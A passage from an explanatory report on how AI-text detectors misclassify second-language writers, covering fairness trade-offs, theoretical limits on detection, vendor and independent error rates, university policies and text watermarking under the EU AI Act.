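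The gap can be much wider in practice, and it can affect native speakers. *Amplifying, Not Learning* set thresholds so that eight detectors each flagged 5 per cent of informal human writing. At those thresholds, the four strongest flagged between 71 and 98 per cent of formal essays by native speakers, and the other four flagged between 2 and 12 per cent.

### Separate thresholds

A university could set a separate threshold for each group. In the invented example, thresholds of about 43.5 for native speakers and 33.5 for second-language writers would bring both false positive rates to 5 per cent. If machine-written essays have an average perplexity of 30 with a standard deviation of 8, whoever submits them, the single threshold catches 93 per cent of them. The separate thresholds would catch 95 per cent of those from native speakers but only 67 per cent of those from second-language writers.

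With separate thresholds for native speakers and second-language writers, a detector could flag an essay with a perplexity of 38 if a native speaker handed it in and clear the same essay if a second-language writer did. Some students would then have a reason to claim to be second-language writers, and native speakers who write plainly could object that they don't get the same allowance.

The university would also have to know which students are second-language writers, and nationality is a poor guide. A British student may have learned English after another language, and a student from Singapore may have spoken it since infancy. Even if the university labelled every student correctly, it would apply the same threshold to a near-native Swedish speaker and an intermediate Japanese speaker.

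Garland proposes finer divisions. A university would collect essays known to be human-written, sort them by first language, degree programme, year of study and type of task, measure the false positive rate in each category, and set thresholds or restrict the detector's use accordingly. Garland considers this feasible with existing resources. But two language groups, ten programmes, three years and three types of task make 180 categories. To have 391 texts in each, the number Ozaman used for a single threshold that was still imprecise, the university would need about 70,000 essays known to be human-written.

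A detector might avoid flagging most learners' essays even if it was trained without labelled examples of them. *Amplifying, Not Learning* describes a classifier trained this way and tested on essays from the Cambridge First Certificate, an English exam for learners. Two versions, built on different language models, flagged at most 13 per cent of these essays while catching 90 per cent of text from unfamiliar models. A third version flagged 46 per cent of the essays.

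### Equal error rates and equally reliable flags

Suppose a university's detector flags 5 per cent of human-written essays and 90 per cent of machine-written ones, for both native speakers and second-language writers. If 10 per cent of native speakers' essays and 20 per cent of second-language writers' essays are machine-written, a flag is correct 67 per cent of the time for native speakers and 82 per cent of the time for second-language writers. The 10 and 20 per cent figures are invented, and native speakers could just as well have the higher rate.

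The university might prefer a flag to be equally reliable for everyone. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the equation that links the two goals:

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of machine-written essays that the detector misses. For second-language writers in this example, $p$ is 0.2. With a PPV of two thirds, as for native speakers, and an FNR of 0.1, the equation gives a false positive rate of about 11 per cent. Honest second-language writers would then face more than twice the risk of a false flag that honest native speakers face, because others in their group used AI more. At the same PPV, the detector could keep their false positive rate at 5 per cent only by missing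 60 per cent of their group's machine-written essays.

An imperfect detector cannot give two groups the same PPV, false positive rate and false negative rate if their base rates differ. Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk score. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were true, because 51 per cent of the black defendants in the data reoffended, against 39 per cent of the white defendants.

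Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions. In each group, the share of people with a given score who have the predicted trait should match that score. People with the trait should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people without it. They proved that all three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and that they can hold approximately only if the situation is close to one of these two cases.

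An honest student has good reason to care most about the false positive rate, because it is the risk of being wrongly accused. But if a university equalises that rate across first-language groups, a flag becomes weaker evidence against students in whichever group uses AI less. A panel that took this into account would be counting a student's first language as evidence for or against them, which many people would find as objectionable as the original bias. Ignoring the difference would lead the panel to overestimate the strength of some accusations.

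The theorem does not justify gaps as large as those on the TOEFL essays. Suppose that 10 per cent of the essays in each group are machine-written, the detector catches 90 per cent of these, and its false positive rate is 5 per cent for native speakers and 23.1 per cent for second-language writers. A flag is then correct 67 per cent of the time for native speakers and 30 per cent for second-language writers, so the detector is unfair by both standards. For the flags to be equally reliable, about 34 per cent of second-language writers' essays would have to be machine-written, compared with 10 per cent of native speakers' essays.

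The conflict also nearly disappears when a detector is very accurate. If it catches 99 per cent of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of human ones, more than 99 per cent of its flags are correct at a base rate of either 10 or 20 per cent. The detectors that ETS trained on GRE essays may be nearly this accurate.

### The limit set by overlapping styles

A detector's maximum accuracy depends on how differently people and models write. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) expressed this limit using the total variation distance, or TV. For any set of texts, there is some probability that a model's text belongs to it and some probability that a person's does. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all sets. It is 0 if people and models produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce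 the same text.

The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so the detection rate cannot exceed the false positive rate by more than TV. From this, Sadasivan and colleagues derived a limit on the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random model-written text above a random human one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \frac12 + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

If the total variation distance between human and model-written text is 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector with a 1 per cent false positive rate could catch at most 21 per cent of model-written texts. If 10 per cent of the texts checked were model-written, at most 70 per cent of the texts it flagged would be model-written.

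Nobody can calculate the total variation distance (TV) for real essays, because there are too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues made a rough estimate by sorting all tokens into five groups and comparing the sequences of groups in web text and in the output of four sizes of GPT-2. The estimated distance was smaller for larger models, and they expect more advanced models to come closer to human text.

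The total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is at least as large as the gap between any detector's detection rate and its false positive rate. For the lexical diversity classifier that Kendro and colleagues trained, that gap was 94 percentage points on a small test set, which suggests that TV was high for that TOEFL question. But the models were writing in their default style. The limit on detection is likely to matter more when someone asks or trains a model to write like a particular group of people, a case that Sadasivan and colleagues also consider.

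### Longer texts

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that detection is possible even when the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine writing is small, if there is enough text. Each additional sample provides more evidence, so the TV between a collection of human texts and a collection of machine texts approaches 1 as the collections grow, unless people and models write identically.

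An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that every sentence is either plain or elaborate, and that a model writes plain sentences 60 per cent of the time and an average person 40 per cent of the time. For one sentence, TV is 0.2. A detector flags a text if more than half of its sentences are plain, and each sentence is independent of the others. The last column is for a person whose sentences are plain 55 per cent of the time:

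| Length of text | Flagged if by the model | Flagged if by an average person | Flagged if by a plain writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sentence | 60% | 40% | 55% |
| 15 sentences | 79% | 21% | 65% |
| 101 sentences | 98% | 2% | 84% |

For the average person, a longer text solves the problem. Chakraborty and colleagues found the same tendency in experiments with news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two passages from the same source instead of one.

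An exam essay of 250 to 300 words has only about 15 sentences, and they are not independent, since one person wrote them all in answer to one question. Chakraborty and colleagues calculate that dependent samples add less evidence, so a detector needs more of them. Their example of a favourable case is a social media account with many posts. Sadasivan and colleagues object that a teacher cannot ask a student to write several essays for one assignment. Garland suggests that a narrow exam question may also make people's and models' answers more alike.

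Text length may matter particularly for second-language writers. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin reported that its false positive rates differed significantly between native and non-native writers only for texts under its 300-word minimum. Most ICNALE essays fall below that minimum.

The last column of the table shows that the remedy, a longer text, makes the detector more likely to flag the plain writer. The detector compares that writer with an average person, and it treats the stronger evidence that the writer is not average as evidence of a machine. A detector that knew the plain writer's habits could eventually tell that writer from the model, but the amount of text needed grows with $1/\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the TV for a single sample. The plain writer's $\delta$ is 0.05, a quarter of the average person's, so the detector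 would need about 16 times as much text.

### Which group is closer to the models

The limit applies to any group of writers, so Garland uses it to set a minimum false positive rate for each:

$$\mathrm{FPR}_{\text{group}} \ge \mathrm{DR} - \mathrm{TV}(\text{group}, \text{model})$$

Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of model-written essays, and TV is 0.6 between the model and second-language writers and 0.9 between the model and native speakers. The detector must wrongly flag at least 20 per cent of second-language writers' essays, while the formula sets no minimum for native speakers. The formula doesn't determine which group is closer to the model, and if the two distances were exchanged, native speakers would face the 20 per cent minimum instead.

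In Garland's illustration, 10 per cent of students write within a total variation distance of 0.05 of the model. A detector that catches 80 per cent of the model's essays must wrongly flag at least 7.5 per cent of honest essays on average, or about 750 if 10,000 students each hand in one. If the student closest to the model is at a distance of 0.05 and no student may face more than a 1 per cent risk of being wrongly flagged, a detector can catch at most 6 per cent of machine-written essays.

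Garland stresses that these inputs are illustrative, but argues that they are plausible because the 2023 detectors flagged 61 per cent of the TOEFL essays. That figure does not prove that human and model writing overlap. The formula shows that overlap forces a detector with useful power to make false accusations, but a poor detector or a badly chosen threshold can also produce them. Log-Rank's 100 per cent rate on the Wordvice manuscripts, for example, mostly reflected its threshold.

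If a classifier separates a group's essays from model essays, the total variation distance (TV) between them must be large for that group and task. The near-perfect GRE detectors therefore suggest that second-language writing on that test overlaps very little with the ChatGPT essays. But if a classifier fails, the two kinds of writing may overlap, or a better classifier may exist. Garland acknowledges this difficulty and recommends measuring false positive rates directly instead of estimating TV.

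In some direct measurements, detectors wrongly flagged learners less often than native speakers writing formally. When *Amplifying, Not Learning* set the threshold to catch 90 per cent of model text, the false positive rate was about 0.1 per cent for the First Certificate essays and 8 per cent for native speakers' formal essays. Rates were also very low for informal and dialect writing, and high for academic prose. The paper attributes the pattern to how typical the writing is, not to whether it is standard English. By that account, the TOEFL essays would have been at risk because they were conventional, not because learners wrote them. Every version of the classifier flagged native speakers with formal styles too often.

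## Commercial detectors and how institutions use them

ETS trained its near-perfect detectors for a single exam. Universities usually buy a detector instead, often as part of the plagiarism checker they already have, and much of what they know about its error rate comes from the company that sells it.

### Vendors' figures for learners

Turnitin (2024) reports that its detector wrongly flags 0.86 per cent of texts by second-language writers and 0.87 per cent of texts by native speakers. The company tested about 9,000 human-written texts from ICNALE, from a collection of American school essays called ASAP, and from PELIC, a learner corpus built at the University of Pittsburgh. The detector flags a text if it classifies more than 20 per cent of the sentences as machine-generated, and it does not process texts under 300 words.

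Pangram claims a much lower rate. Emi (2025), in *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?*, reports false positives on 0.032 per cent of 25,021 learner texts, or eight texts in all, which the company had kept out of its training data. All the figures below come from vendors:

| Detector | Texts by second-language writers | Length | Second-language writers flagged | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
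| Turnitin, April 2023 model | Part of the 9,000 | 300 words or more | 1.35% | 1.30% of native speakers |
| Turnitin, December 2023 model | Part of the 9,000 | 300 words or more | 0.86% | 0.87% of native speakers |
| Pangram | 25,021 from ELLIPSE, ICNALE, PELIC and the 2023 TOEFL set | No 300-word minimum | 0.032% | 0.01% of all texts |
| Pangram | Turnitin's three collections | 300 words or more | 0.02% | 0.00% of native speakers |
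| GPTZero, quoted by Pangram | 91 TOEFL essays | No 300-word minimum | 1.1% | Not given |

Emi does not state the threshold behind Pangram's figures. GPTZero's 1.1 per cent counts only definite labels. GPTZero also marked 6.6 per cent of the TOEFL essays as possibly containing AI text, so a teacher who acted on both labels would wrongly suspect seven of the 91 writers.

Emi says Pangram's false positive rate for learners is not significantly higher than its general rate of 0.01 per cent. At the general rate, however, 25,021 texts would produce two or three false positives, and eight or more would occur by chance only about four times in 1,000. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives a lower rate for academic essays, 0.004 per cent. By the company's own figures, learners therefore face several times the usual risk of a false positive, although three in 10,000 is still very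 small.

Emi's comparison overstates Pangram's advantage over Turnitin. It sets Pangram's 0.02 per cent against 1.4 per cent for Turnitin, which is the rounded rate of a model that Turnitin had replaced 16 months earlier. Pangram's rate would still be about one-fortieth of the newer model's.

Turnitin's 300-word minimum strongly affects its result. It excludes most ICNALE essays, so the learner figure presumably comes mainly from the Pittsburgh texts. In an earlier Turnitin test without the minimum, the false positive rate on texts of 150 to 300 words exceeded the company's 1 per cent target, and the rates for native and second-language writers differed significantly only at that length. Turnitin also acknowledged that it had no comparable set of full-length university work by both groups, so the groups differed in more than first language.

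Short texts are riskier partly because of how Turnitin combines its scores. Its model scores passages of about five to ten sentences, moving forward one sentence at a time, and gives each sentence a weighted average of the scores of the passages that contain it. Suppose the model wrongly flags ten sentences in a term paper of 150 sentences. Teachers would not see the resulting figure of 7 per cent, because Turnitin shows them no percentage below 20. The same mistake in a 15-sentence essay would flag most of it. Turnitin warns customers that results for texts of a few hundred words are mostly all or nothing.

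The company changed its English model again in October 2026, so the learner figures are for an older version. It says it tests each new model on 700,000 papers from before ChatGPT to keep the overall false positive rate below 1 per cent. When customers ask about bias against second-language writers, it describes the training data but gives no error rate.

### How the newer detectors work

Most of the detectors that Liang and colleagues tested in 2023 relied on perplexity. Turnitin, Pangram and GPTZero now sell trained classifiers. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes how Pangram's developers train on pairs of texts, using a model to write a close match, called a mirror, for each human text.

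Training a classifier on model essays that mirror human ones could help learners. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 1,000 human essays, 100 of them plainly worded, and 1,000 model essays, 600 of them plainly worded. Plain wording is six times as common among the model essays, so the classifier will learn to treat it as a sign of machine writing. If the developer instead has the model write one mirror of each human essay, in the same style, about 100 of the mirrors will be plain, and plain wording will not help the classifier distinguish the two groups.

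Emi says Pangram's prompts for mirrors include instructions to write like a non-native speaker. The company also runs its partly trained model on human writing, picks out the passages that look most like AI text, and adds them to the next round of training. Its training data cover many languages and include informal English from social media and reviews.

These methods give good reason to expect fewer errors on learner text, but they depend on how well the mirrors imitate learners. Models do this badly in some respects. Claude, for example, exaggerated capitalisation errors when imitating weak students. A classifier could learn to recognise such bad imitations, but this would not protect a learner who writes plain, correct English.

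A trained classifier may still use perplexity. Turnitin tells customers that nobody programmed its model to measure perplexity, and also that its classifiers learn to detect differences in word probability. Both statements can be true, because a network can learn to associate predictable wording with machine-generated text without anyone writing that rule. The company adds that it may not be able to explain individual results feature by feature, so a student contesting a flag may have no specific feature to dispute.

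The vendors' test collections also leave out much of the writing that universities mark. ICNALE and ELLIPSE contain short essays on general topics. *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing* (2026) assumes that second-language academic prose is a distinct register whose recurring features make it predictable. Formal writing by native speakers caused many false positives in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, so a master's thesis by a second-language writer could be harder to classify correctly than anything in the vendors' tables.

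### Independent tests

The most detailed independent comparison, Jabarian and Imas's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on model texts written to match them. The human passages came from news articles, blogs, novels, résumés, product reviews and restaurant reviews. Depending on the genre, Pangram wrongly flagged 0 to 0.8 per cent of them, Originality.ai 0 to 2.2 per cent, GPTZero 0 to 2.4 per cent, and an older open detector based on RoBERTa 31 to 78 per cent. The researchers, both at the University of Chicago, declare no financial interest in any of the companies.

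Jabarian and Imas did not treat second-language writers as a separate group, and none of their six genres is student writing. They also chose a threshold for each detector and genre that best separated human from machine text in the same passages they used to calculate the rates. Pangram's threshold was 0.0021 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, so a score of 0.01 would mark a review as machine-generated and a novel as human. A teacher cannot choose thresholds this way without already knowing which texts are machine-generated. Pangram's error rates on longer passages stayed close to zero at the other thresholds the researchers tried, so that result is more trustworthy than the others.

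Jabarian and Imas recommend that institutions start from a policy cap, the highest false positive rate they will accept, and adjust the detector's threshold to meet it. They then compare detectors by how much machine text each still catches. At a cap of 0.5 per cent, only Pangram could still detect AI text well. The threshold is only guaranteed to meet the cap on the kind of text used to set it, so a university that set its threshold using novels would have no guarantee about the false positive rate for its second-language students.

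Other tests also favour Pangram. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked it first of seven detectors and GPTZero second, and found that Originality.ai caught more AI text but also flagged more human text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts, including research abstracts, Wikipedia pages and Reddit posts. Neither flagged any, though the true rate of false positives could still be as high as 1.8 per cent. Some of the abstracts probably had second-language authors, but the test did not separate them.

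Vendors' figures for their rivals deserve particular caution. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) put Originality.ai's false positive rate at 9.24 per cent, four times the highest rate that Jabarian and Imas found a year later. The product may have improved in between, and the generous thresholds explain some of the gap, but the choice of test texts probably matters too.

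Detectors have done worse on texts that people and models wrote together. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original paper abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but often flagged them after light AI editing. Whether those flags are errors depends on whether the rules allow such editing. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) reports that Lucky Atamhenwan put 81 sample essays through Turnitin and concluded that it may overstate minor AI use and understate heavy use. Many second-language students use AI lightly to correct their English, so they are the most likely to get a high score for a small amount of help. Turnitin says its detector mostly ignores Grammarly's grammar corrections but will probably flag text from Grammarly's paraphrasing tool.

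The Czech researchers' test of Plagramme reported results for second-language writers separately. Plagramme's false-positive rate on the TOEFL essays was 23 per cent, while Pangram reports zero out of 91. Pangram's true rate could be as high as 4 per cent, but that is still far below Plagramme's, so the two products differ. A university therefore cannot judge the product it has bought by another company's figures or by an average for "AI detectors".

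### How well teachers recognise AI text

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) describes these frequent users as accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text. Fortune (2025) reports that a panel of human judges can outperform automated tools in a controlled setting, but that such expertise is uncommon and individual judgement is inconsistent.

The evidence on learner writing is less encouraging. Stowe and colleagues' expert readers did no better than guessing, and the instructor who marked ChatGPT's imitations of non-native writers missed nearly all of them. Frequent ChatGPT users probably do well because they recognise a model's usual style, which helps less when a student has asked for plain English with mistakes.

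Teachers have usually read a student's earlier work, an advantage that these experiments removed. A sudden change in style is a reason to ask questions, but a second-language writer's English can improve quickly, and a tutor's corrections can change an essay in a day. Some teachers in the studies Bagni cites would have taken such an improvement as proof of AI use.

### Universities that adopted, limited or dropped detectors

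Turnitin released its AI detector in April 2023, and by July almost 98 per cent of the institutions that used Turnitin had enabled it, according to Campus Technology's *Turnitin AI Detection Rates* (2023). It had checked 65 million papers and flagged 10.3 per cent, about 6.7 million, as containing at least 20 per cent AI text. If Turnitin was right that it wrongly flags at most 1 per cent of human papers, at most 650,000 of those flags were false, or about one in ten. If the true rate was 5 per cent, almost half could have been false.

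Soon after the launch, Turnitin's Annie Chechitelli conceded that the detector was producing different results in real-world use than in the company's laboratory. Higher Ed Dive reported that Turnitin responded by raising its minimum length from 150 to 300 words. Vanderbilt University turned the detector off that August. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) recounts that Vanderbilt had run about 75,000 papers through Turnitin the previous year, so a 1 per cent error rate would have meant about 750 false flags. That figure assumes that people wrote all the papers, but the true number would be only slightly lower.

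University policies on AI detectors vary widely in 2026. Mashabane surveyed nine South African universities, including Cape Town, Stellenbosch and the Witwatersrand, for *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (2026). Some had stopped using detectors, one had never adopted them, and many stressed that a score cannot be conclusive evidence of misconduct. *AI Detection Tools in Higher Education* (2026), by a committee at Boise State University in Idaho, recommends against buying detectors or using their output as evidence. The University of Kentucky warns its teachers that a detector's accuracy can change within a semester, as companies release and retire language models.

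Other colleges are increasingly connecting Turnitin and Pangram to Canvas, the software through which students hand in their work, according to Sharkey's *AI Detectors in College Classrooms* (2026). Pangram can then scan every submission automatically. This is one academic's impression, but the change would matter for second-language writers. Emi warns that when teachers choose which essays to check, they may check second-language students more often. Scanning every essay removes that bias, but it also exposes every honest student to the detector's errors.

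Regulators have concentrated on assessment. In November 2026 the Office for Students, which regulates higher education in England, and Advance HE, a charity that supports university teaching, published research based on the views of 244 staff and 91 students. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, cites the research's finding that students could use AI to complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard with little effort. Goldbach, who founded a plagiarism-software company, concludes that universities should assess how students develop and defend their work. The OIA's ruling in the 2025 Turnitin case was mainly about the university's procedure, not detector accuracy.

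In 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had held back a detector of its own, in part because the tool might harm groups such as students of English as a second language.

### What referral figures can and cannot show

A university might find that it refers international students for suspected AI use more often than home students. This alone would not show that its detector is biased. Suppose that the detector flags 40 of 1,000 international students and 20 of 1,000 home students, and catches 90 per cent of AI essays. For the home students, a false positive rate of 1 per cent and AI use of 1.1 per cent would produce the 20 flags. At least two explanations would fit the figure for the international students:

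| Explanation | AI use among international students | False positive rate for them | Flagged | Honest students among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They use AI more | 3.4% | 1% | 40 | 10 |
| The detector errs more often on their writing | 1.1% | 3% | 40 | 30 |

The referral figures are the same in both cases, but a quarter of the flagged students are innocent in one and three quarters are in the other. Both explanations are plausible. Emi points out that second-language students are more likely to use tools such as ChatGPT to improve their writing, and enough such use will set off a detector.

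Figures on penalties are even harder to interpret, because they also depend on what students admit to, whether they appeal and how well they argue in English. An upheld accusation doesn't confirm that the detector was right if the panel relied on its score. A university could learn much more by running its detector on coursework that native and non-native English speakers submitted before ChatGPT was released.

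Surveys give only a rough idea of the true rate of AI use. Do cites a 2026 survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, in which 94 per cent of undergraduates used generative AI for assessed work and 12 per cent put its text directly into their submissions. The 94 per cent includes uses that many universities allow. Students may also hide their use, and the rate for second-language writers could differ from the average.

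### Arguments for and against using the scores

Supporters of detectors argue that unaided human judgment is worse. "People being bad on their own, so we need AI detection," Jabarian said in Chicago Booth Review's *Can You Catch AI-Written Reviews?*, adding that the best detectors now work very well. Pangram complains in *Yes, AI detection can be accurate* that administrators decided detection was impossible because OpenAI had failed at it, and overlooked other companies' progress. If a university bans detectors, its teachers will still form suspicions, and nobody will have measured how often those suspicions are wrong.

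Detectors, even imperfect ones, may also deter students who expect a check from handing in a chatbot's essay. Accuracy tests cannot measure this effect. The share of British undergraduates who submit AI text directly rose from 3 per cent in 2024 to 12 per cent in 2026, so any deterrence has not stopped the growth, though the rise might have been steeper without it. Students in the same survey also reported fearing false accusations, and an honest second-language writer who shares that fear might avoid permitted help or deliberately write less carefully.

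The most common defence of using detectors is that a score should only start a conversation. Turnitin tells teachers not to use its percentage as the sole basis for action. Do, who runs an education-technology company, thinks a score can justify a closer look but never a verdict, and wants universities to publish the false positive rate they assume.

*Heads we win, tails you lose*, a critique by Bassett and colleagues (2026), argues that researchers cannot test detectors in real conditions, and markers cannot verify a score, because the true origin of a submitted essay is unknown. They think that looking for typical AI phrases, running a second detector or comparing the essay with the student's earlier work does not solve this, because each invites the marker to confirm an existing suspicion. They also reject classifying work as either "human" or "AI" when a student wrote it with AI, and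 conclude that scores do not meet the balance of probabilities, which requires an accusation to be more likely true than not.

That conclusion is too strong as a general claim. Researchers can measure false positive rates on essays written before ChatGPT, and a low enough rate can make guilt much more likely than not. But a panel needs the rate for writers like the accused student. The vendors' figures for learners come from general essays, so the critics' argument is stronger when the accused is a second-language student writing in an academic discipline.

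American federal courts judge expert evidence under the Daubert standard, named after a 1993 case. Judges consider whether others can test a method, whether it has a known error rate and whether experts in the field accept it. Mikros (2025) argues in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* that detectors' high false positive rates for non-native writers raise doubts under these criteria. The standard does not bind a university's misconduct panel, but the same criteria are relevant there. Turnitin publishes error rates, although Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the company had declined to make its detector available for testing.

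Goldbach contrasts detecting machine-generated text with proving plagiarism. When a student copied a paragraph, a university could produce the source and its publication date, and nobody could dispute them. A detector's score comes with no such source, so the outcome depends on what the university does after the flag.

The conversation carries risks for second-language writers, who may have to explain their word choices aloud, in their second language, to someone who has already seen the detector's score. The panel may then mistake what they say for an admission, as happened in the OIA case.

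## Evidence of origin that does not depend on style

A university could look for evidence of how an essay was written instead of judging its wording. The text may contain a watermark from the model, the company that runs the model may have kept a copy, or the student may have a record of writing it.

### How a watermark works

A text watermark is a pattern in a model's word choices that readers cannot see but software with a secret key can find. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes an influential method. Before the model chooses each token, the software running it uses the key and the preceding tokens to split the vocabulary at random into a favoured list and the rest. It then multiplies the odds of choosing a favoured token by $e^{\delta}$, where $\delta$ sets the strength of the watermark.

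If $\delta$ is 2, the odds of a favoured word rise about 7.4-fold. When two words are otherwise equally likely and only one is favoured, the model chooses the favoured word 88 per cent of the time. A favoured word that had a 1 per cent chance rises only to about 7 per cent, so the watermark is weak wherever a sentence has one obvious continuation.

Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the favoured tokens in a text. If the favoured list holds a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, a text of $T$ tokens written without the watermark should contain about $\gamma T$ favoured tokens by chance. The test compares this with the actual count, $G$:

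$$z = \frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

If the favoured list holds a quarter of the vocabulary, a text of 200 tokens would contain about 50 favoured tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200 \times 0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 6.1$. A person's essay with 55 favoured tokens has a $z$ of 0.8, and a watermarked essay with 90 has a $z$ of 6.5. Kirchenbauer and colleagues discuss a threshold of $z > 4$, which here means at least 75 favoured tokens, and give its false positive rate as 3 in 100,000. That rate assumes the count is normally distributed, but the exact probability in this example is about 6 in 100,000, which is still tiny. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also reports that the $z$-score produces more false positives than expected, and offers an exact test.

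A writer's proficiency should not affect how often their words fall on the favoured list. A learner who writes "banned" and a native speaker who writes "shunned" each have a one-in-four chance of choosing a listed word, because the key determines the list without regard to how common or predictable a word is. According to *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), the number of favoured words in unmarked text follows a binomial distribution that depends only on the length of the text and the size of the list.

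### Repeated phrases

Like the log-likelihood test for overuse, the binomial calculation assumes independent draws. Repeated phrases violate this assumption, because a given token is either always or never favoured when it follows the same preceding tokens.

Suppose a learner arguing about smoking in restaurants keeps repeating the wording of the question. Of the 200 tokens in the essay, 80 come from 20 choices that each occur four times in the same context, and the other 120 occur once. The expected count is still 50, but each repeated choice now adds either four or nothing to the count. The probability of reaching 75 therefore rises from about 6 in 100,000 to about 5 in 1,000. Since Durrant and Schmitt found that non-native writers reuse collocations more than native writers do, counting every repeat could bring back a small bias against second-language writers.

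A watermark test can avoid excess false positives from repeated text by counting each combination of token and context only once. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) does this by grouping tokens by shared context, and shows that the test then keeps its intended false positive rate. Some risk remains if the key never changes and many students memorise the same template. If a 40-token opening happens to contain 16 favoured tokens instead of the expected 10, the expected $z$ of every 200-token essay that uses it is almost 1 higher, so any false positives would cluster among those students. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) cautions that favoured-list methods do not seem able to guarantee few false positives on every possible text while also reliably detecting the model's own output.

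### Which models mark their text

Google already watermarks most of the text its models generate, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. It uses SynthID-Text rather than a favoured list. The model draws several candidate words according to its usual probabilities, and the key and the preceding tokens determine which one wins a knock-out tournament.

Anthropic watermarks text from its Claude models with a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the watermark key changes only the source of randomness, so Claude will not pick a word it would otherwise have avoided. The marking applies worldwide, and by December 2026 it covered the current models and many older ones. However, six of the older models may not reliably mark their text if a developer changes certain settings, according to Anthropic's *How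 Claude marks AI-generated content*.

Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT text in the European Union, and that businesses building on its models can choose to add the watermark. A student in Manchester would therefore get watermarked text from Claude but not from ChatGPT. Students can also run an openly available model on their own computers with no watermark.

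These companies are responding to Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in machine-readable form and make it detectable. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems, and a grace period for existing ones ended on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

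The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the law. *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, lists its main requirements for text. Companies must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) and must make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. Universities may still struggle to get access to these detectors because, according to the Portuguese law firm PLMJ, the code restricts watermark detection in free-form text to specialists, as it is less reliable. Anthropic lets eligible organisations, including educational ones, apply to use its detector, and OpenAI is giving researchers access first.

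### How reliable detection is

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's own figures for its watermark detector. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the detector catches about 80 per cent of watermarked 200-token passages, but 17 per cent after someone changes a quarter of the words.

The fall is steep because changing a word also disrupts the test for the next few words. In SynthID-Text, a typical setting makes each choice depend on the four preceding tokens, so the mark survives at a position only if that token and the four before it are unchanged. If someone changes a quarter of the tokens at random, the mark survives at about 24 per cent of positions ($0.75^5$). OpenAI's method may use a different number of tokens, but any method that relies on preceding tokens has this weakness.

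Editing also makes a positive result less reliable. Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays come from a marked model. At the rates for unedited text, the detector flags 80 of them and 9 human essays, so 90 per cent of its flags are right. If everyone who used the model changed a quarter of the words, the detector would flag 17 of their essays and the same 9 human ones, and only 65 per cent of its flags would be right. A stricter threshold would reduce the false positives but miss even more of the edited essays.

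No provider seems to have published false positive rates for second-language writers. In theory, these rates should match those for first-language writers once repeated phrases are handled properly. A company could check this in an afternoon by running its detector on TOEFL11 and ICNALE.

Outsiders cannot make this check without the key. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to determine from responses alone whether Claude carries a watermark. In the test, the model repeatedly writes a number and then chooses one of four fruits. If a watermark is active, the preferred fruit should shift with the number, because the number is part of the context that determines the choice.

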